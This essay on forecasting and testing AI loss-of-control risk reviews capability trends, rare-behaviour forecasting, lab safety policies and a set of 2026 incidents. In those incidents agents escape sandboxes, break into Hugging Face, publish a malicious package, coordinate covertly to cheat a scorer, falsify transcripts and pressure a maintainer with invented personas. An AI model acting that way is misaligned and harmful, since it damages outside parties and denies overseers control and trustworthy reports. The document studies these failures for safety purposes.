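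Benchmarks might instead overstate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on benchmark trends. A 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam argues that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly.

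Much of this gap could arise because METR times people who are new to a task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so a job that takes a contractor three hours might take a maintainer between 10 and 36 minutes. Naam accepts that familiarity can explain a tenfold difference, but not the whole gap. Which timing is more relevant depends on the danger. An agent doing a laboratory's research competes with experts who know the project well, whereas an agent breaking into an unfamiliar network can't draw on such knowledge.

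### Forecasts that new models overtook

AISI's work on cybersecurity shows how quickly an estimate can become outdated. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which cut the expected wait for a tenfold increase from about 27 months to 16. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

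AISI had cautioned that its fitted curve was not a prediction. It had also checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check covers uncertainty about the existing data, but it can't show whether the next models will improve faster.

AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, which made its longest estimates uncertain. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, so a forecaster who counted only new releases would have missed this improvement.

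Another forecast failed by a wider margin. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out any reasoning, which matters because monitors rely on that reasoning to catch sandbagging. This time horizon doubled roughly every year, and the trend held when the researchers removed individual models or benchmarks. Using data up to April 2026, they estimated that the horizon would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate was uncertain because Astra could complete nearly all the tasks, and the plausible range was 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes that the original forecast gave for 2028.

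Outsiders may also be slow to see a trend change because companies keep their newest models private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could have mistaken the change for a single jump at Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) A forecast based on public releases can therefore start months behind the systems a laboratory already uses.

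### Predicting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers can also forecast how a finished model will behave after release. They might test 1,000 prompts and see nothing alarming, then release the model to users who send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate what will appear at the larger scale.

The first step is to measure each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific answer, researchers can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Measuring p gives more information than recording a pass or fail because it distinguishes a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance, even if neither produces a harmful answer during the test.

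The next step uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a prompt with that score is, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts. If scores for rarer prompts stay on the line, ln p shrinks toward zero by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

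Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a failure, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, it will shrink by a third twice more, to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a failure probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%. A developer who had collected one response to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

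The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among 90,000 prompts, that a model would give dangerous chemical or biological information. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere, while varying its background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where no test instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

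Jones and colleagues checked predictions for samples at most about a thousand times larger than the test. A popular model handles tens of thousands of times more prompts than that in a day. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Attackers who adapt their prompts would break that assumption, and a model that recognises tests could make the measured probabilities misleading. Even an accurate forecast would cover only how often a model tries to move its weights. Evaluators would need separate evidence on whether it would succeed and whether people could stop the copies.

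### No known danger level

The 160-hour threshold in the example above was arbitrary, and no published forecast contains a better-founded one for prepotence. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A month is a convenient unit of work, but nothing suggests that people lose the ability to intervene at that point. AISI states that it cannot determine from its evidence when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the abilities it measured would work against defended systems.

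Some experts connect the trends to a loss of human control. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects systems that emerge from rapid self-improvement to be able to overpower human civilization easily. The date is extrapolated, but the claim about overpowering civilization is her judgement and goes beyond any measured trend.

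The danger level would also shift as defences changed, and a time horizon contains no information about the defenders. Neither does the copying rate in the simple model of copying and removal.

Researchers could calibrate the trend using smaller losses of control. They could test models with different time horizons to see whether the agents can keep replicating while human defenders try to remove them, and so find the horizon at which the defenders no longer can. That threshold would apply only to one network with one set of defences, and extending it to all of humanity would still be guesswork.

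## Evidence from inside the laboratories and from incidents

Tests and forecasts cover only the conditions that somebody thought to set up. AI systems at work also encounter broken tasks, badly configured networks and one another, and in 2026 this led to alarming behaviour that nobody had been testing for. The best-documented cases happened during evaluations of hacking skill.

Records of use also contain far more attempts than a test does. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) for unauthorised access to outside systems, and found it in six runs. If such runs were spread evenly, a tester who tried 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. But four of the six were repeats of one exercise, so a test that included that exercise could have caught the behaviour easily, while most other tests would have missed it.

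### Use inside the company

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current standard as a risk assessment of a single model when it is publicly deployed. By then, the company's staff may have been using the model for months. Some models are never publicly deployed. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size alone would not have marked it out as unusually dangerous.

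A model can affect outside systems before its training is over. In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run could not find a file it needed, so it used a stranger's exposed login token to look for it on Hugging Face.

Critch and Krueger's idea of a "deployment event" does not require the users to be customers, so it can include a company's internal use of a model, and a check at public launch could come too late. Internal use is still easier to reverse than the release of open weights, but only while the model stays on machines the company controls.

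### METR's assessment of four companies

METR examined AI companies' internal use of their models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose in the joint public report.

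METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

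The agents completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills that a rogue deployment would need in order to survive. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, so the sceptics' objection to most sandbagging experiments applies less to its conclusion.

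The upper limit is the more useful finding for prepotence, because agents that could not survive one company's determined effort to remove them could hardly survive an effort by everyone. This reasoning applies only while the agents stay on the company's machines, and it may not hold for long, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

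Two METR reviews that autumn covered only Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

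This kind of access can change expert opinion. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found in its October study of Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in sealed environments with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet through a shared server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they then used exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into parts of the company's production systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents were mainly looking for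 clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter its owner's live database.

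Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it failed to abort its task.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to measure their full ability. The report lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented people to press the project's human maintainer to accept it.

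The maintainer refused. AI systems had outperformed skilled human persuaders in the AISI and Oxford experiments, but a maintainer reviewing a stranger's code has more reason to be suspicious than the participants in those experiments did. One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would fail, and AISI describes the margin in several of its cases as narrow.

None of these incidents came close to prepotence. Their effects were limited, and investigators found that the agents were trying to complete or cheat at assigned tasks, not seeking lasting power. The incidents do test whether skilled organisations recognise and contain unexpected behaviour by their own systems.

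### How long recognition took

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time before the operator recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Nine days from the start of the break-in |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR in August | About seven months |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Unnoticed until that search |
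| AISI's runs, 25–28 July | AISI's security team | Up to three days |

OpenAI had earlier warnings than the nine days suggest. Its agents began leaving one another messages on the package server in mid-May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to communicate, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. After finding that agents had taken control of it, staff shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about, and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to communicate.

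Different people at OpenAI had therefore seen important parts of the problem and treated them as technical faults. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. Critch and Krueger anticipated this kind of failure, in which developers have information about a system's behaviour but do not see what it implies.

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

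AISI and OpenAI took less time to contain the incidents than to recognise them. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon after its investigation began. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the model family, but on 29 July it found one more version in use.

But by then the attack was over. Hugging Face had cut off access on 13 July, and a large share of the agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The Mythos 5 run ended when its session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. The operators in these cases did not have to stop agents that kept going, so the cases are poor evidence of how well people could do so.

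OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company designed that monitoring after learning what to look for.

### Whether earlier tests had predicted the behaviour

METR's spring assessment had found a general pattern of agents overstepping their limits when a task is hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to believe that their task had no permitted solution. Difficulty does not fully explain the overstepping, however, because other agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

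The scale and severity were much less expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot". AISI had not anticipated how far its agents would go. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

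Once Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The earlier checks had missed behaviour that was common under particular conditions, which supports Barnett and Thiergart's warning that testers may not know what to look for.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. This reverses the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave well. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

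Anthropic's first account, in July, largely accepted the model's claim that it believed its surroundings were fake, and attributed the incidents to operational failures. The company later withdrew that interpretation and described the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Testers therefore cannot safely dismiss harmful behaviour just because a model thought its surroundings were fake, since it might make the same mistake about the real world.

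In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security firm ESET said the real problem was a "clear design fault", since people had given the models internet access. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but configuration mistakes are common, so a safety case that depends on nobody making one is weak.

Behaviour also varies with the harness. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside a task could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Customers would therefore probably see far less of this behaviour than occurred in the incident, but a test of the finished product could miss what the same model does in a research environment.

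When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more frequent as training progressed. A developer could track that rate during training as an early signal.

### What groups of agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, intending each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

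The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent, during its active periods, issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them to others. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time.

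Later agents also used what the group had learned. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. AISI saw a smaller case in which one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

Estimates of the chance of success over repeated attempts usually treat each attempt as independent, but this assumption fails when agents share knowledge. Suppose an agent has a 6% chance of completing some step. Ten independent agents would have about a 46% chance of at least one success. If each failed agent left notes that raised the next agent's chance by two percentage points, the figure would be about 81%. A tester who extrapolated from ten isolated agents would miss this increase.

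The group showed poor judgement despite its size. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers the scorer required, but they did not use those answers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never implemented that check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and attacked another company in the process. This fits METR's finding that agents were strong at technical work but weak at strategy.

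The agents did little to restrain one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. An excerpt in the LessWrong version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and declined. Copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so adding more copies may increase the amount of work they can do without making dissent more likely.

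Evaluating one agent would therefore not settle whether a group of agents was prepotent. A larger test could put hundreds of agents on a shared network with no outside connection and compare their results with those of the same number working alone. The July group still depended on OpenAI for computing power, and its activity collapsed when many of the runs ended.

### What the public record leaves out

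In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed to a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The organisations that run the systems largely decide how much of that information becomes public.

OpenAI chose the period that outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The three investigators spent six days at the company and could not run the main model. They relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.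 About 7% of those transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, and the investigators could not rule out others.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want a full inquiry to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The July investigation covered neither question. METR expects that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

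Investigators also depend on the companies' goodwill. In its spring assessment, METR let any participant withdraw without public notice, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Both groups stand by their conclusions. Their candour about these pressures makes the positive findings more credible, but it gives less reassurance about problems that the reports do not mention.

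The known incidents are also a biased sample because most were found through a chain of discoveries. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, its announcement helped OpenAI identify the cause, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 may therefore partly reflect when people started looking. An incident confined to one company's internal network would have no outside victim to start such a chain.

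After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by multiplying the numbers caught in two searches and dividing by the number caught in both. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and the wider one found those three and one more, so the same method gives a rough estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, with none missed. The method assumes that the searches were independent and that every incident was equally easy to find. Both searches looked for signs of internet access, so they could have missed an agent that acted only on internal systems or left no trace of its connection in the transcript.

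## How test results are turned into a decision to deploy

Tests and incident reports prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. Several leading companies have published policies that link findings to decisions about training and release. These policies address narrower dangers than prepotence, such as help with biological weapons, but a developer about to unknowingly release a prepotent system would depend on them for a warning.

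### Thresholds, margins and the authority to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out an early and fairly exact rule for acting on test results. Certain abilities would require a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If a model showed one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Anthropic meant its tests to trigger below the level of ability that worried it. It measured the margin between the two in effective compute, roughly the computation needed to train an equally capable model without later improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold margin and planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. A model could therefore be just below the trigger in one round and at almost four times the trigger in the next, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before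 the level that worried Anthropic.

That remainder is small enough that a single technique invented after a test could use it up, since most of the post-training enhancements reviewed by Davidson and colleagues gave more than a fivefold gain. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin because its methods could not predict margins with confidence. It considered the risk minimal, but dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval between tests to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but a developer still can't know whether it has a margin without a way to measure it.

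The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that another reason for a margin is that no team of testers can find everything the public will find after release. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a deployed model turned out to be more capable than the tests had indicated, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Other companies adopted similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that all of them included tests meant to elicit a model's full ability and conditions for halting development. Developers would typically run the tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

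Someone must also have the authority to block a deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The decision needs their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind gives the task to internal councils, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong.

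Most of these people work for the company that wants to release the model, and it can reorganise them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Inability arguments and what replaces them

Companies increasingly present their reasons for deploying a system as a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries, where engineers have to defend the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

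In the simplest safety case, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the system cannot take a step that the harm requires. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic did not need to test for this ability directly if a model failed an easier test of whether it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

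This kind of argument is easy to make while models are weak, but it no longer works once they pass the easier test. By May 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A developer can no longer point to failures on shorter tasks as a reason to dismiss the possibility that a model can replace a researcher, although the measurement does not prove that it can. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

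Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, in which models pass most of the quick tests. The company then can't argue that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't establish that it is high. A laboratory trial with human participants could provide better evidence, but it takes so long that more powerful models are available before it ends.

In its current policy, Anthropic expects developers who can no longer argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities to combine other kinds of evidence: restrictions on what the model can access, monitoring of what it does, and tests of whether it tends to deceive or sabotage. Each kind of evidence has a particular weakness when the danger is prepotence.

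Containment can justify training a model or using it inside the company, but deployment removes much of that containment. Containment can also fail inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server. Monitoring depends on people responding to alerts and on models continuing to write out their reasoning. Evidence of good behaviour covers only the situations testers thought to try, and Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the conditions under which Mythos 5 misbehaved. Good behaviour is also a weaker guarantee against prepotence than against deliberate sabotage, because Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence does not require a harmful motive.

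OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered approach in which one safeguard is meant to limit the harm if another fails. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests and writes down little of its reasoning could make both behavioural tests and monitoring less reliable.

### How replication stopped being a release criterion

Autonomous replication was once one of the abilities that triggered stronger safeguards at Anthropic. Its place in company policies has since shrunk.

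| Date | Policy | Role of autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | 50% success on a set of tasks triggers ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Replaced by a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which prompts further testing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | A research category, outside the tracked categories |
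| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | An example of what the checkpoint might warn of |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not among the four thresholds |

Air and colleagues date the removal of replication from Anthropic's thresholds to version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. But the policies show that the decisive change came in 2024, when replication stopped having an automatic effect on safeguards. After that, it remained only as something the checkpoint might detect, until version 3.0 removed it.

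Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the abilities it had first considered called for ASL-3. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because the ASL-3 safeguards mainly protect against misuse and theft of the weights, and Anthropic had stated in 2023 that a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to steal its own weights. Anthropic also replaced the tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* found the original wording confusing.

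But the explanation covers only a low level of ability. In 2023 Anthropic also sketched a higher level, ASL-4, which might include a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, though people could still stop it with a focused effort. A threshold at that level would come just before a model became prepotent by copying itself, but version 3.4 has no such threshold. The closest of its four thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors.

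OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines research categories as abilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five criteria: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under the updated framework, on the three tracked categories of biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

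In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the new framework, thezvi objected that replication was no longer too immature to track, since AISI had published RepliBench that same week. OpenAI has a point that replication need not be severe by itself, because copies hiding on neglected servers might do little damage. But a system that can replicate is harder to recall, which makes every other dangerous ability harder to correct. The argument that replication is too immature to track is also weaker now, because after both companies had downgraded it, Palisade measured the whole sequence and found that success rose steeply from one model generation to the next.

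Neither company's policy sets a threshold for influence over people. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not understand persuasion well enough to include it, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and use. So research ability is the only one of Critch and Krueger's three routes to prepotence that has a threshold at both companies. This may change at OpenAI, which began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

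Google DeepMind (2025) has moved in the opposite direction, adding harmful manipulation to its framework, along with protocols for models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Its earlier approach centred on warning levels for when a model begins to reason deceptively. Interference with shutdown is closer than deceptive reasoning to the second clause of the definition of prepotence, although the protocols concern a system's operators and not all of humanity.

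### The European duty to assess loss of control

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI requires developers to assess and mitigate four systemic risks, including loss of control. Evidence about replication is relevant to that duty whether or not a company's own policy tracks it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

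A duty to assess a risk does not determine which result should stop a release. The evidence will usually be disputable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* warns that loss of control may always look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when it is just as dangerous, and recommends that regulators adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk. That would also be a reason for companies to track replication even though it is hard to measure. But taken too far, the same reasoning could justify restricting any system on almost no evidence, so regulators would still need to state what finding would change their minds.

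### What a passed test is worth

A passed test should lower a developer's estimate of the danger only if dangerous systems are less likely to pass than safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of systems at some stage of development are dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 such systems, and how they change if concealment cuts the detection rate to 10%.

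| Detection rate | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 20/875, or about 2.3% |
| 10% | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 45/900, or 5% |

In the first case, a pass cuts the estimate by more than half. In the second, dangerous and safe systems pass equally often, so the estimate stays at 5%. The developer would see the same pass in both cases. To know how much a pass should change the estimate, the developer must estimate the detection rate separately, as AISI tried to do by hiding known sandbaggers among harmless models.

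More tests help only if they don't share a weakness. If each test detects 60% of dangerous systems, a system that passed five independent tests would have about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. But if half of the dangerous systems can conceal their abilities well enough that each test detects only 10% of them, that chance rises to about 2.6%, and further tests of the same kind would barely lower it. Meanwhile, 41% of safe systems would fail at least one of the five tests. A developer would do better to look for a test that works despite concealment.

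The starting probability matters as much as the test. A 5% starting probability of prepotence would be far too high for the models of early 2026 if METR was right that agents inside the companies could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down. But developers have no past cases from which to calculate the right probability, and it should rise as models become more capable.

### Two decisions about Astra

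On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The wording means that OpenAI could not make an adequate case that the model lacked these abilities, not that it had demonstrated them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then explained that this finding and the Hugging Face incident had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

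Despite the finding, OpenAI began to roll out the model on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company had stopped arguing that the model was unable to do harm and argued instead that its safeguards were adequate.

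Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for public release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and OpenAI had shelved the release. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a release even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about prepotence, because the problem was visible and the company had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to act on it, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A harder test of the same process would be a model that behaved well for customers but had an ability nobody had elicited, which is probably closer to how unrecognized prepotence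 would look.

### Checks that could come earlier or go deeper

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These attempts test containment against the abilities of existing models, but the next model may find a route they missed.

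In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that large training runs should continue only with a safety case, and by November it had introduced safety cases into its process. A safety case for a run in progress has to cover abilities the model may gain before the next review, so it needs a forecast as well as test results. It should also state in advance which result would halt the run, because a team that has spent months and a lot of money on training will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

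Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to explain away a worrying test result, but they need enough access to the model. They need to be able to train the suspect model, which worked best in AISI's auditing game, as well as prompt it. They also need to see its raw reasoning and the configurations that staff use.

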